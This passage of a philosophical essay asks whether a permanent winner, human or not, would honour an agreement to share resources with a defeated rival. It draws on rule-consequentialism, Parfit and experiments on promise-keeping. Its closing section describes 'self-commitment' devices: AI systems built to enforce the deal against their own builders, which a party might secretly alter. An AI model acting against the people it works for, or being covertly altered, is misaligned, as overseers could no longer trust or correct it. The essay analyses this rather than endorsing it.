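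B can correctly answer that A's children will learn to keep promises anyway, and that "except to defeated rivals" is an extra clause to teach. But the clause is short and would let A keep 5,000 units, so A would gain from adding it unless it made A's members trust one another much less.

If A is a single mind with no successors, Hooker's formula seems not to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions versions of the theory that fit rules to small groups or even individuals. Those versions would be bad for B, because the best rule for A alone to adopt now is to keep everything.

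B can give a better reply by assessing the rule across everyone who might have won. Harsanyi defines a strategy as a function that assigns an action to every situation an agent could face, so "share if you win, and accept your share if you lose" is a single strategy. Two real agents could each have won or lost, and B's defeat doesn't change how good the strategy was for both of them. This reply doesn't rely on imaginary people or future contests, so it works even for a solitary winner.

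It does require A to disregard the fact that it won. Harsanyi says that someone making a moral judgement may know their own position but must try to ignore it, because it is morally irrelevant. An impartial winner already has a reason to accept that its position is irrelevant, but a winner that cares only about its own projects doesn't.

A might also object that the benefits of the rule are all in the past. B has already signed and kept the peace, and sharing now won't make either happen again. But a rule-consequentialist judges a rule by what would happen if people accepted it, which doesn't change when A wins. The rule doesn't have to bring benefits every time someone follows it.

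How much this helps depends on why A became a rule-consequentialist. One argument in the encyclopedia starts from people's moral convictions. Most of us think it wrong to break promises, steal or attack the innocent, and rule-consequentialism explains these convictions with a single impartial principle. A winner persuaded by this argument has no reason to change its mind after winning. Another argument is that judging acts by rules produces better outcomes because it leads to better decisions. If that was A's only reason for judging acts by rules, it now has a reason to stop, since judging this act directly would leave it with 5,000 more units.

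### Whether losing half the future is a disaster

Hooker's code includes a rule that people should prevent disasters even if they have to break other rules to do it. A can try to use this exception if it thinks B will waste its share. In A's view, handing over that share would mean losing half of everything that could ever be achieved, which sounds like a disaster.

*How Much is Rule-Consequentialism Really Willing to Give Up* (2016) might seem to strengthen A's case. Hooker had argued that the disaster rule can't be extremely demanding, because teaching everyone to make such sacrifices would be too great a burden. The paper argues that this limit doesn't apply to reducing existential risks, which threaten humanity's whole future. A could say that giving B half the future is like an existential catastrophe half the size.

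But the disaster Hooker requires depends on how serious the wrong is. *Reasons for Rule Consequentialists* (Woodard 2022) quotes his remark that "It takes the threat of a small disaster to justify breaking a small promise". He requires larger disasters to justify stealing or seriously injuring innocent people. He also thinks that a good person wouldn't break a solemn promise about something important to prevent a small loss. A promised half of all resources, so only a correspondingly larger disaster could excuse A from keeping the promise. Losing the 5,000 units can't be enough, because those units are what A promised to give up.

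The exception has to pass the same test as the rest of the code. If everyone knew that a winner may withhold a share whenever it thinks its rival's projects are worthless, nobody would sign an agreement with a totalizing system. A system that values rival use at −0.5 would then get the contest, worth 2,000 to it, instead of the agreement, worth 2,500. So even by its own values, it should want a code that doesn't count B's ordinary use of its share as a disaster.

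This reply fails for a system that values rival use at −2, because the agreement was worse for it than the contest. If B had known that the system would claim the exception, B would have refused to sign, and the system would have been better off by its own values. Such a system has the most sincere claim that sharing would be disastrous, but it knew this when it signed.

A narrower exception could still be worth having, such as one for cases where B turns out to be planning to torture the beings it creates. It would make the agreement somewhat less reliable, but might prevent something terrible. If both sides had logarithmic values and expected the winner to invoke the exception one time in ten, each would lose 0.17 of the 1.70 that the agreement was worth, or 0.017 if they expected it one time in a hundred.

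The promise still matters when the exception applies. Woodard imagines a series of cases in which you have promised to celebrate a friend's birthday but could prevent some harm by breaking your word. The harm ranges from trivial to disastrous. Woodard thinks you have a reason to keep the promise in every case, even those in which you should break it because preventing the harm matters more. If Woodard is right, A should withhold only as much as it must to prevent the disaster, and hand over the rest.

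It may be hard to say exactly where a disaster begins. Woollard (2022) explains in *Hooker's rule consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions* that Hooker accepts that the exception for disasters is vague and doesn't think this undermines the theory. That seems reasonable for someone deciding whether to miss a birthday party, but the vagueness is more worrying when the winner stands to gain 5,000 units and nobody can overrule its judgement.

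### Smart's charge of rule-worship

Smart (1956), in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, asks why anyone should follow a rule when they know that breaking it would do more good. His "extreme" utilitarianism is act-utilitarianism, and his "restricted" utilitarianism judges acts by rules. Like most act-consequentialists, he accepts that rules are useful guides. But if we have worked out the consequences and are sure we have been impartial, he thinks sticking to the rule is "superstitious rule-worship".

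He compares a moral rule to a nautical almanac that gives a ship's position correctly 99% of the time. Suppose sailors can also work out their position by a long calculation that is always right. It would be absurd for sailors who had done this calculation, and trusted it, to follow the almanac when the two disagreed.

Smart applies this to the secret desert-island promise. In his version, he has promised a dying friend to give the friend's fortune to a jockey club, but a hospital could do more good with the money. Smart expects he would keep the promise out of habit, but thinks he ought to give the money to the hospital.

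Unlike the almanac, a promise depends on trust. The stars stay where they are whether or not sailors trust the almanac, but B signed because it expected A to follow a rule. If winners calculated afresh each time, parties would make fewer agreements, so a rule can achieve something that correct calculations can't. Smart could reply that B has already signed, and nothing A does now can change that.

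He also asks why an act should gain anything from belonging to a class of acts that usually do good. He compares this to picking a man to play for Australia because all his brothers have. This is a good question for someone who thinks that only good outcomes can justify an act, but Hooker answers that a rule-consequentialist needn't think so. A rule-consequentialist may want above all to act in impartially defensible ways, and may believe that following rules justified by their consequences is how to do that. The theory consists of a test for which rules are justified and the claim that these rules determine what is wrong. It doesn't include a further aim of producing as much good as possible, so it can forbid an act that would do so without contradicting itself.

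That seems to answer the charge of incoherence, but only for agents with the motivation Hooker describes. If A's deepest aim is to fill the universe with pleasure, or with temples, it does have the further aim, and it will see giving up 5,000 units to keep the rule as superstition.

### Whether good rules acquire exceptions

Another objection, developed by David Lyons in *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965), is that rule-consequentialism ends up requiring the same acts as act-consequentialism. If stealing would do more good than not stealing in some situation, a rule that forbids stealing except in that situation seems better than one that always forbids it. We can add such an exception for every situation in which following the rule would be worse, until the rule allows exactly what an act-consequentialist would do. Smart had noticed a shorter argument for the same conclusion. If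 "do whatever has the best results" is itself one of the rules, it will conflict with any other rule that doesn't have the best results.

This objection and the charge of rule-worship present the theory with a dilemma. Following its rules looks irrational if they don't change to fit each case, but the rules seem to add nothing if they do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers from the mid-1960s to the mid-1990s thought the theory couldn't survive such objections. Hooker still discusses both objections in *Rule-consequentialism's essence and rationale* (2026).

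He replies in the encyclopedia that a rule can be better to *follow* without being better to *accept*. A long list of exceptions takes a lot of time and effort to teach. It also tempts people to decide that an exception applies whenever they would gain by it, and others who know this will trust them less. The best code therefore contains fairly simple rules, which sometimes require acts that don't have the best results.

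Some of this reply is weak against a winner, because the exception for permanent victory takes only a few words to state and a powerful enough mind could learn thousands of exceptions with almost no effort. Temptation is a better reason to reject the exception, since A might be too quick to believe that its victory was permanent. But if A really has won for good, it could say that it isn't misusing the exception.

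Assurance is the strongest part of the reply because it doesn't depend on complexity or mistakes. Even if every winner understood the exception perfectly and used it only after a permanent victory, others would know about it beforehand and wouldn't sign the agreement. Using the exception would gain a logarithmic winner 0.30, but having no agreement would lose each side 1.70 in expected value. Lyons's procedure leaves out this loss because it adds exceptions by looking at cases in which the agreement already exists.

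A could try a cleverer exception, such as "keep divisions unless you have won for good and the other side didn't know about this exception". B would have signed without knowing about the exception, so A could keep everything. Rule-consequentialists usually rule out such exceptions by requiring that a moral code be suitable for everyone to know. If everyone knew about this exception, it could never apply.

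Not every consequentialist accepts that moral rules must be public. Smart reports that Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, thought a utilitarian probably shouldn't spread the doctrine too widely, since most people would apply it badly. A winner that thinks the best morality can be partly secret could adopt the cleverer exception. B should ask a prospective partner whether it would be willing to publish all its rules about breaking agreements, but the answer would bind only a winner that thinks morality must be public.

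### Parfit's route

Parfit argues for rule-consequentialism from a principle he draws from Kant, rather than from the aim of producing good outcomes. The principle is that we ought to act on the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally choose. Each person imagines having the power to decide which principles everybody will accept. Parfit argues that everyone would have sufficient reason to choose the principles that would make things go best, and that there is no significantly different set that everyone would have sufficient reason to choose. He concludes that we ought to act on the principles that would make things go best, as rule-consequentialists believe.

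The difficult step is to show that people who would lose under the best principles could still rationally choose them. Parfit imagines a woman called Blue, who would die young under these principles, as would the people she loves. Under any significantly worse set, several million other people would die young instead. Even if Blue gives a stranger's well-being only a millionth of the weight she gives her own, she has sufficient reason to choose the best principles, though Parfit doesn't claim that she must. But the people who would lose under a worse set couldn't rationally choose it, because they have both personal and impartial reasons to reject it.

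If B has billions of members, A's members are in a position somewhat like Blue's. They would be worse off under a rule that winners must share, but they could rationally choose it for the sake of everyone who might end up on the losing side.

Parfit also uses the argument to answer objections like Smart's. He admits that if all that ultimately matters is how well things go, it is hard to see why making things go best would be wrong. On his version, breaking the agreement is wrong because it violates principles that everyone could rationally choose. The principles' good consequences explain why people could choose them, but the obligation comes from the fact that everyone could choose them.

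This could give one kind of winner a new reason to share. Suppose A cares about B's members and wants to act on principles it could justify to them, but had thought consequentialism required it to keep everything. Using Parfit's argument, A can take consequences seriously without accepting that conclusion, and can stop treating the agreement as something that was useful only until the contest ended.

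A selfish winner has no such reason to keep the agreement. Parfit says his argument fails if people have reason only to fulfil their own desires or promote their own interests, because some of them would then have no reason to choose the best principles. He thinks such theories of reasons are false, but a winner that holds one will reject the premise that everyone has reason to choose those principles.

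A totalizing winner, A, can accept every step of Parfit's argument and still keep everything. A agrees that everyone could rationally choose the principles that make things go best, but holds that those principles devote all resources to its god. If everyone accepted them, as Parfit asks us to imagine, there would be no rivals and no need to share. Parfit would have to reply that A is wrong about what is worth wanting, as B already says.

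Harsanyi didn't expect his own theory to do any better against such a winner. He thought rational argument could establish only what to do *if* one wants to act in a way that an impartial and sympathetic observer would approve of.

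## How winners have treated such agreements in experiments

Whether winners want to act in a way an impartial observer would approve of is partly an empirical question. Economists have studied it by letting people make an agreement before they know who will be lucky or powerful, then giving those who turn out lucky or powerful a chance to break it. The prizes are small and all the winners are human, but the experiments show how often people pay when nobody makes them.

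### Villagers who could leave a shared pool

*Risk Pooling, Commitment, and Information* (Barr, 2003) reports an experiment with 678 people in 23 Zimbabwean villages. Each person chose one of six gambles and then guessed which of a researcher's hands held a blue counter. A correct guess won the gamble's high prize, and a wrong guess won the low one. The safest gamble paid 100 Zimbabwean dollars either way, and the riskiest paid 400 or nothing. A day of casual labour earned about 200.

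The villagers played twice, about a day apart. In 20 of the villages, they could form groups between the two rounds that would share their winnings equally. The sharing was binding in eight of these villages. In six others, members could secretly leave the group after seeing their own result and keep what they had won. In the last six, members could do the same, but only by raising a hand in front of the whole meeting.

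Seven of the 32 winners who could leave secretly did so (22%), compared with one of the 34 who had to leave publicly (3%). None of the 64 members who had drawn low prizes left, since they had nothing to gain by leaving.

So more than three-quarters of the winners shared even when they could have left in secret. But the secrecy was imperfect because, as Charness and Genicot point out, members could infer something from the payment they received, especially in a small group. In a group of two, for example, one member would almost certainly notice if the other left.

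Winners wouldn't have gained much by leaving, either. If two people each take a gamble that pays 300 or 60 and pool their winnings, the one who wins 300 can expect the other to bring 180 on average. Sharing therefore costs her about 60, less than a third of a day's wages. In a group of five, it would cost her about 96.

Barr also warns of a selection problem. People could break an agreement only if others had let them into a group, and neighbours may have turned away anyone they expected to leave. The chance to leave also put people off joining. About 69% joined a group when sharing was binding, compared with 41% when members could leave secretly and 36% when they could leave publicly. If everyone who stayed out would have left in secret after winning, only about 32% of villagers would have been willing to share a win. That estimate is too pessimistic, because 31% stayed out even when nobody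 could leave, so they must have had other reasons. But the true figure for villagers in general could be well below 78%.

This problem is worse for B, because a villager who distrusts one neighbour can join a group with another, while B has to make its agreement with whichever rival it has.

Public exit almost stopped people from leaving, but it didn't encourage them to pool more. No group had more than five members when exit was public, though groups of ten formed when it was secret. Barr suggests that some people didn't trust themselves to resist temptation and stayed out to avoid the shame of giving in. Others may have wanted to avoid open conflict with a neighbour who cheated them. Barr and Genicot (2007), in *Risk Sharing, Commitment and Information*, also find that people sometimes share more when defections are hidden. They suggest this is because punishing a defector also hurts the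 punishers, or because people foresee their own weakness.

### The same game after a cyclone

*Natural Disaster and Risk-Sharing Behavior*, by Islam, Leister and colleagues, reports a similar experiment in 45 villages in coastal Bangladesh. Cyclone Aila had flooded 24 of the villages in 2009 but not the other 21. About 94% of the people who could join a group did so, which leaves much less room for selection than in Zimbabwe.

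The table gives the share of all group members who left, whether they had won or lost. Counted this way, the Zimbabwean rates are about half the rates for winners alone.

| Villages | Left when they could do so secretly | Left when they had to do so publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh, not flooded | 34% | 24% |
| Bangladesh, flooded | 8% | 3% |
| Zimbabwe | 11% | 2% |

On average, half of the members would win their gambles. If nearly everyone who left was a winner, as in Zimbabwe, then about two-thirds of the winners in the unflooded villages broke the agreement when they could do so secretly. This result is much less comforting than Barr's, and it comes from a sample that includes nearly everyone.

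People in the flooded villages kept their agreements to share far more often. They also took riskier gambles and formed slightly smaller groups. Islam and colleagues' model predicts that both should have made leaving more tempting, so the researchers conclude that something else must have discouraged it. They think it was mainly trust and concern for others that had grown out of the disaster. Their model doesn't show this by itself, because the neighbours' disapproval could equally have discouraged leaving. The large difference in *secret* departures is better evidence, though even there members might have guessed who had left.

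The flooded and unflooded groups also differed in other ways, such as education and income. These characteristics probably don't explain the whole difference in results, because the results were much the same in a subsample that Islam and colleagues had matched on them. If the flood explains the difference, an event a few years earlier changed the rate of secret departures fourfold among people who lived near one another. B would then learn little from how often people in general keep their agreements, and more from what A and B have been through together.

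### When the next windfall may go to the other side

The villagers would go on living together after the experimenters had left, so some of them may have shared in the hope of benefiting later. Charness and Genicot tested that motive separately. They put students in Los Angeles into anonymous pairs, and in each round one of the two, chosen at random, received an extra 200 units. Each could then give the other any amount. After every round, each pair had an 80% chance of continuing in some sessions and a 90% chance in others.

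When both students had the same basic income, the lucky one would have had to give 100 units to make them equal. On average, the lucky students gave 28 units when the chance of another round was 80%, and 55 when it was 90%. More cautious students, who had risked less in a separate investment task, also gave more. This fits giving as insurance better than giving out of generosity, since there is no obvious reason for cautious people to be more generous.

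The students couldn't communicate, so they had no explicit agreement to keep, and the experiment doesn't measure whether people keep agreements. It does show that much apparent generosity comes from the prospect of needing help later, as models of risk-sharing without enforcement predict. A permanent victory would remove that part of the motive.

Giving also fell when the students had unequal basic incomes, although the model predicted a rise. Charness and Genicot suggest that people may share more readily with someone they see as part of their own group. If this explanation is right, it is a bad sign for B, because two rival value systems are far less alike than two students with different basic incomes.

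They also describe an earlier experiment by Reinhard Selten and Axel Ockenfels that had no later rounds. Three players each had a two-thirds chance of winning 10 German marks. Before learning the result, they decided how much they would give to the losers if they won, and the great majority pledged something. The pledges were binding, so the experiment showed that players were willing to agree to share, but not whether they would still choose to share after winning.

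### Agreements between people who didn't yet know their roles

In some experiments closer to A's position, players agree on how to divide money before they know which of them will have power, and those without power can't respond to what the others do. *Conformity Preferences and the Rawlsian Sense of Justice* (Cecchini Manara, Faillo and Sacconi, 2025) brings together three such experiments.

Sacconi and Faillo published the first of these experiments in 2010. Two active players and a passive one had €12 between them. Each active player could take a quarter, a third or a half, and the passive player got whatever was left. Before playing, each group had to agree on a rule by an anonymous vote, but the players were free to break it.

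Of 64 people whose groups had agreed on equal thirds, 43 (67%) kept to it. Of 30 people whose groups had agreed to leave the passive player with nothing, 29 kept to it. People evidently find it easier to keep an agreement that gives them the most money. But the agreement to share seems to have changed what some people did, because 22 of the 43 had taken half for themselves in an earlier round without an agreement.

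In *The social contract in the lab*, Faillo, Ottone and Sacconi studied a larger version with 332 students in Milan and Trento. Three powerful players and one powerless player divided 60 tokens, each worth €0.50. Each powerful player could take 15, 18 or 20 tokens. The powerless player got whatever was left, which was an equal share if all three took 15 and nothing if all three took 20.

In the baseline treatment, the students played without an agreement. In the others, they first voted on a rule without knowing their roles. Each group had ten attempts to agree unanimously and would not get to play if it failed. All 69 groups agreed, and 63 of them chose the equal split. The students then received their roles at random, and the powerful players could take whatever they liked.

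In one treatment the groups stayed together. In two others, the experimenters moved one powerful player from each group to another group, and these newcomers learned which rule their new group had chosen. In one of these two treatments, but not the other, the rest of the group also learned which rule the newcomer's old group had chosen.

| Treatment | Number of powerful players | Kept the agreed rule |
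|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 42 | (under 5% took only 15 tokens) |
| Agreement, same group | 54 | about 50% |
| Agreement, newcomer's old rule unknown to the others | 66 | 39% |
| Agreement, newcomer's old rule known to everyone | 87 | 44% |

An agreement that nobody could enforce had a large effect. Without one, 74% of the powerful players took the maximum of 20 tokens. When the groups stayed together after agreeing, 37% did, and most of the rest took 15. On average, this would leave the powerless player with about 8 tokens, compared with about 2 without an agreement. Even with an agreement, then, the powerless player could expect only about half of the 15 tokens due under the rule that nearly every group had chosen.

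Faillo and colleagues conclude that people comply more when they are grouped with the people they made the agreement with, and that having chosen the same rule isn't enough. The raw differences in the table are weak evidence for this, because gaps of 6 and 11 percentage points could easily arise by chance among so few players. The stronger evidence is indirect, in that players in the mixed groups were significantly less likely to expect others to comply, and players who didn't expect this were much less likely to comply themselves. The two kinds of mixed group were about the same in both respects, so knowing that the newcomer had chosen the same rule elsewhere didn't seem to help.

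If the conclusion is right, B should worry about changes of leadership. A's negotiators might feel bound by an agreement they made with B, but their successors will only have inherited it. Unlike the newcomers in the experiment, who had voted for an equal split with somebody, A's new leaders may never have agreed to share with anyone.

### Whether choosing in ignorance is enough

A student who votes for a rule before knowing her role is both considering what would be fair, or at least prudent, and making an agreement with others. Marcon's *Liberal-egalitarianism as a fair joint commitment* describes an experiment that separates the two.

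Pairs of students in Trento earned money together by turning words into codes. One student in each pair, chosen at random, had ten minutes for this, and the other had six. Before they knew who would get the extra time, they chose from five rules for dividing the money. One rule split everything equally, one gave everything to a single person, one let each student keep what they had produced, and one rewarded output per minute. The fifth let each student keep what they had produced in the first six minutes, and the pair shared what was produced in the extra four.

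In one treatment the pair had to agree on a rule. In another, each student chose alone, and in a third, each chose alone but later learned the other's choice. After the work, every student could confirm the earlier choice, switch to another rule or name the percentage they wanted for themselves. A random draw then determined which student's decision would apply to the pair.

The rule that shared only the product of the extra time was the most popular first choice in every treatment, but it was significantly more popular among students who had to agree than among those who chose alone. Marcon, Francés-Gómez and Faillo (2020) conclude in *Distributive Justice in the Lab* that an actual agreement was necessary for much compliance afterwards.

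This result suggests that people may not naturally act on the policy they would have chosen before the outcome. The students who chose alone had also picked a rule without knowing the outcome, so they might have been expected to stand by it. Whether they had agreed on the rule with somebody seems to have mattered more to them. An updateless agent could reply that the students were being irrational, or that one student's private choice gave the other no reason to reciprocate. The experiment tested how people behave, so it doesn't settle which theory of rational choice is correct.

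Cecchini Manara and colleagues also discuss a 2022 experiment with the same task and rules, in which about 60% of the students who had agreed on a rule kept to it. Among those who had chosen the popular rule about extra time, 68% complied if they had agreed in an anonymous written chat, compared with 54% if they had only exchanged formal offers. This difference seems to come from what the students expected of each other, because it disappeared once the analysis accounted for their expectations.

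Of the students who broke the agreement by abandoning the rule about extra time, 37% switched to letting each person keep what he or she had produced, and 26% switched to an equal split. Both are familiar principles of fairness, but a student who could see everyone's results could also tell which principle would pay her the most. Similarly, a winner that reneges may not think of itself as greedy, because it may now believe in a different principle that awards it the 5,000 units.

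### What the people who complied expected

In all the experiments with a vote, people who kept the agreement generally expected others to keep it too. Faillo and colleagues asked players what they thought the others would do and what they thought the others considered right. When the two conflicted, their choices followed what they expected the others to do.

Players answered these questions after making their own choices, so some who had taken 20 tokens may have tried to excuse themselves by saying that everyone else would do the same. Faillo and colleagues tested for this and found no sign of it, although their sample may have been too small to detect it.

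Cecchini Manara and colleagues explain the pattern with a model that they call conformity preferences. It draws on Rawls's idea of a sense of justice, a desire to do one's part in fair arrangements when others do theirs. In the version that Faillo and colleagues set out, a person's overall motivation is

V = U + λ × F × T.

Here U is what the person gains materially, λ is how much the person cares about acting on agreed principles, and T is how well the outcome satisfies the principle. F runs from 0 to 1 and is how far the person complies multiplied by how far the person expects the others to comply. If either is zero, the moral part of the motivation disappears.

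For A, let M be λ × T when A shares as agreed, and let *e* be how fully A expects B to comply, from 0 to 1. F is zero if A keeps everything, so A will share only if M × *e* is greater than what it loses by sharing. If *e* is 1, M has to exceed 0.30 for a logarithmic winner and 5,000 for a linear one. If *e* is 0.5, the thresholds are 0.60 and 10,000 respectively, so a linear winner would have to care about the agreement more than about everything else it could do with all its resources.

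But it isn't clear what *e* means after a total victory, when B has nothing left to do. A could take it to be the likelihood that B would have shared if B had won. People sometimes reason this way when they say of a defeated enemy, "They would have done the same for us." Or A could decide that reciprocity doesn't apply when only one side still has a choice. The experiments don't show which is more natural. In the game with 60 tokens, the powerless player couldn't comply or refuse, so the expectations that mattered were about the other *powerful* players. Each of them may have wondered whether she would be the only one to hold back.

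A single winner has no fellow winners, but if A is a civilization, its officials and factions are in much the same position as the three powerful players. Each may be willing to give up part of the winnings only if the others do too. The civilization could then break the agreement even if most of its members want to keep it, because each expects the others to break it.

Faillo and colleagues mention a related theory, guilt aversion, which Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg helped to develop. According to this theory, people feel guilty when they fall short of what they believe others expect of them. Such guilt could lead a winner to share even when no other winners are left, provided that B still expects its share. But A could reduce its guilt by first convincing B that it will receive nothing. Lowering B's expectations wouldn't matter to a winner that cares about keeping its word.

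### Larger stakes and stranger winners

Powerful players in the 60-token game gave up at most €2.50 by keeping the agreement, and about half of them refused to keep it. This suggests that hardly anyone would give up half of everything. The comparison is even worse for B because the students had other money. For a student with €10,000 to live on, €2.50 is 0.025% of the total. A has no other resources, so it would be giving up half of everything it has.

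However, the agreements in these experiments were as slight as the stakes. The students had voted a few times on a computer with people they couldn't identify, and some may have seen the vote as part of a game. A treaty that ended years of danger, and that both sides had sworn to keep, would presumably bind the people who made it more strongly. The better compliance after only a few minutes of written conversation supports this. Both the sacrifice and the seriousness of the promise are greater for A than in the laboratory, and we can't tell from experiments with small sums which increases faster.

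Power without equals is harder to reproduce in an experiment. In the villages, public exit reduced breaches in every group, which suggests that some winners shared because their neighbours were watching. The anonymous students had less reason to fear anyone, so their results are a better guide to how a total winner would behave. But they knew that experimenters would study their choices, and they may have brought habits into the laboratory from daily life, where they depended on other people. A winner that has ruled alone for a thousand years may have lost those habits.

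Chance also decided who won in all these experiments. A real contest might favour the side more willing to deceive its rivals and break minor agreements along the way. In that case, the winners would be less faithful on average than the people who entered the contest.

The experiments differ most from the case of a totalizing winner in what the winners valued. The villagers and students were sharing with people much like themselves, who would spend the money on ordinary things. There is no sign that any of them thought the loser's spending would be worthless, let alone evil. A totalizing winner would think so, which gives it a further reason to renege, and these experiments don't show how many people would resist that reason.

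The experiments are even weaker evidence about a winner that isn't human. The model of conformity preferences treats λ as something to measure, and assumes that everyone in a society has the same λ because they belong to a group that has made an agreement. Faillo and colleagues' version also assumes that λ is above zero. That is clearly true of many people, who may owe it to their upbringing or, if honour is an evolved shortcut, to natural selection. But an agent with neither background could understand the agreement perfectly and still have a λ of zero. Making it more intelligent wouldn't change this unless its values already contained something from which a concern for agreements could develop.

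So these results can help B estimate *q*, the probability that the winner will share, only if the winner is reasonably like the people in the experiments. If it is, even the lowest compliance rate in the 60-token game, 39%, would make the division worth about 2.66 to each side in the running example, compared with 2.0 for the gamble. But B shouldn't start from 39% for every possible rival and adjust it slightly for how unlike people that rival is. The people who complied had a human motive for doing so, and B would first need evidence that its rival has that motive.

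## Writing a division that the winner will have reason to keep

A and B can influence *q*, the chance that a winner will share, through the terms they choose before either of them wins. The terms affect how much the winner has to give up and whether it is ever free to refuse.

### Promising a smaller share

Suppose both sides have logarithmic values and expect whoever wins to have some weak reason to pay, such as a mild dislike of breaking its word. They estimate that this reason will be worth 0.05 on the winner's scale. An even split would cost the winner 0.30, so it would renege. But it would hand over any share *s* that costs it no more than 0.05. The largest such share satisfies

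4 − log₁₀(10,000 − *s*) = 0.05.

The winner then keeps about 8,913 units, and *s* is about 1,087, or 11% of the total.

At even odds, this agreement is worth (3.95 + 3.04)/2 = 3.49 to each side, compared with 2.0 for no agreement and 3.70 for an even split that the winner honours. The smaller share secures 88% of the possible gain, and the winner gives up only a sixth as much value as it would under the even split. This is because the loser's first 1,087 units take it from 0 to 3.04, and the other 3,913 would add only 0.66.

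| Worth of the winner's surviving reason | Largest share it would hand over | Value of the agreement to each side beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 50% | 3.70 |
| 0.10 | 21% | 3.61 |
| 0.05 | 11% | 3.49 |
| 0.01 | 2.3% | 3.17 |
| 0.001 | 0.23% | 2.68 |

The parties can only guess how strong the winner's reason to share will be, and overestimating it is much worse than underestimating it. If they are sure that the winner would hand over 11%, they should prefer an even split only if the winner is more than 88% likely to keep to it. In the experiment with 60 tokens, only about half of the powerful players kept to an equal split even in the most favourable treatment.

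The calculation assumes that the winner's reason to keep its promise has the same weight whatever share it promised, as it would if the winner feared a fixed penalty. The weight may instead grow with the share promised. Suppose it would be 0.5 for a promise of everything, and proportionally less for smaller promises. The winner would then hand over at most about 25%. If the weight for a promise of everything were less than about 0.43, the winner wouldn't hand over anything, because it would lose more by giving up even the first unit than the promise of that unit weighs.

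If both sides have linear values, each can expect 5,000 units on average beforehand whether the loser gets half or a twentieth, and the benefit of avoiding a destructive contest is the same. But a small share gives the side that is falling behind less reason to keep the peace. If fighting would destroy 20% of all resources, a losing B that expects 500 units does better to fight once its chance of winning the fight exceeds about 6%. With an even split, that threshold rises to 62.5%. Rivals with linear values therefore need a share small enough that the winner will hand it over and large enough to stop the loser from fighting, and there may be no such share. Rivals with logarithmic values have a much wider range of workable shares. Such a loser, expecting 1,087 units, would fight only if it had about a 78% chance of winning.

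### Making the share cheaper to give

The winner can also give up less by sharing if the loser's share contains what the loser most wants. Suppose A has logarithmic values and B can use only 1,000 units. If A promises B those 1,000 units and then wins, it loses 0.046 by keeping the promise, which is within the 0.05 that its weak reason to keep it would justify losing. If B wins, it can give A the other 9,000 units and lose nothing. The outcome is then the same whoever wins, so neither has anything to gain from the contest. A gets 3.95 for certain, which is better for it than an even split, and B gets everything it wants.

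Forethought thinks that a small fraction of all resources might give many such easily satisfied views a nearly ideal future. It also warns that as people become enormously rich, they may turn to whichever of their preferences have the most slowly diminishing returns. A party that sincerely expects to stop at 1,000 units may find uses for the rest once it owns 10,000, so the agreement should state a number rather than promise the loser "whatever the winner doesn't need".

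The parties may value different kinds of resources too. In an example from Forethought, a majority with fairly ordinary moral views takes the Milky Way, and a minority of total utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible, takes all the other galaxies within reach. They may also differ in whether they want resources now or later, and in how willing they are to gamble on a distant galaxy that aliens may already occupy.

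Suppose that half of the 10,000 units are nearby and half are far away. A counts each nearby unit as 1.5 and each distant unit as 0.5, B does the reverse, and both have linear values. If the agreement gives each side the half it prefers, the winner gives up only 2,500 by its own count instead of 5,000. Beforehand, the agreement is worth 7,500 to each side, compared with 5,000 for the gamble. Linear systems without such differences in taste can't gain this way, and Forethought expects large gains between linear systems to be rare.

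Some goods can satisfy both sides at once. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might create a society whose members are very blissful and very wise. A shared project like this is also harder to renege on than a transfer of resources, because the winner would have to dismantle something it values.

An agreement can give a hostile winner more reason to share by restricting what the loser does with its part. If A counts every unit that B uses as −0.5, an even split leaves A 7,500 worse off than keeping everything. But A may object only to some of B's projects, such as creating beings that suffer. Forethought suggests restricting how people may use what they gain from such deals, to prevent them from building weapons or committing what others see as serious wrongs. If a restriction left B with only projects that A valued at zero, sharing would leave A 5,000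 worse off instead of 7,500. A could easily enforce the restriction after winning. B should insist on a short and specific list, though, because A could use a ban on "harmful" projects to stop everything B wants to do.

If B cares more than A does about the near future, A can start giving B resources before anybody has won. What B has already received and used no longer depends on A's promise.

### Removing the moment of choice

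A winner can still refuse to hand over the share it owes, however small or well chosen that share is. Forethought describes several devices that would keep either side from reaching a point where it could safely choose whether to hand over the share. They don't depend on the winner having a good reason to share, so they could bind even a linear system with no respect for promises. But the parties have to set them up while both are still strong.

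Under *balanced growth*, A and B agree to grow in proportion, so that neither can ever take everything. If one grows too fast or seizes resources, the other retaliates while the breach is still small. Arms control has worked partly in this way. The United States and the Soviet Union used satellites and inspections to check that each was limiting its nuclear arsenal, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also restricted their defences, so that both stayed vulnerable to attack. A and B might likewise each keep a way to disable the other's most dangerous capabilities.

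How closely the two sides must match in strength depends on what they value. If the alternative is an even split, a side whose utility is logarithmic in resources gains by attacking only if its chance of success is above 92.5%. When fighting would destroy 20% of all resources, the threshold is 62.5% for a side with linear utility and about 54% for one that also counts each unit its rival uses as −0.5. Two hostile systems would therefore have to stay almost exactly equal. The arrangement fails if one side can secretly build something that gives it a decisive lead, which Forethought fears might be fairly easy.

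*Staged renegotiation* limits how much the parties must settle at once. A first agreement might cover only the resources they could use within 20 years, and commit them to negotiate again towards the end of that time. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be. But a side that has become much stronger will demand better terms at the next stage. If both sides foresee this, they may race to become stronger, and the original agreement may collapse. They could reduce this danger by keeping the old terms in force until both agree to new ones, although that gives up some of the flexibility that made a short agreement attractive.

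Under *self-commitment*, each side would hand certain decisions to AI systems that carry out the agreement even against their builders' interests. The systems might transfer the share themselves, or damage their own side if it tried to renege. To deter a winner from keeping 5,000 promised units, a system would have to threaten at least 5,000 units of damage, or 7,500 if the winner values each unit its rival uses at −0.5. If the system had only a 50% chance of detecting the breach, even a threat to destroy everything would barely deter a linear winner. The main weakness is that B may be unable to verify what A's system will do, and if A can secretly alter it, B is relying on A's promise again.

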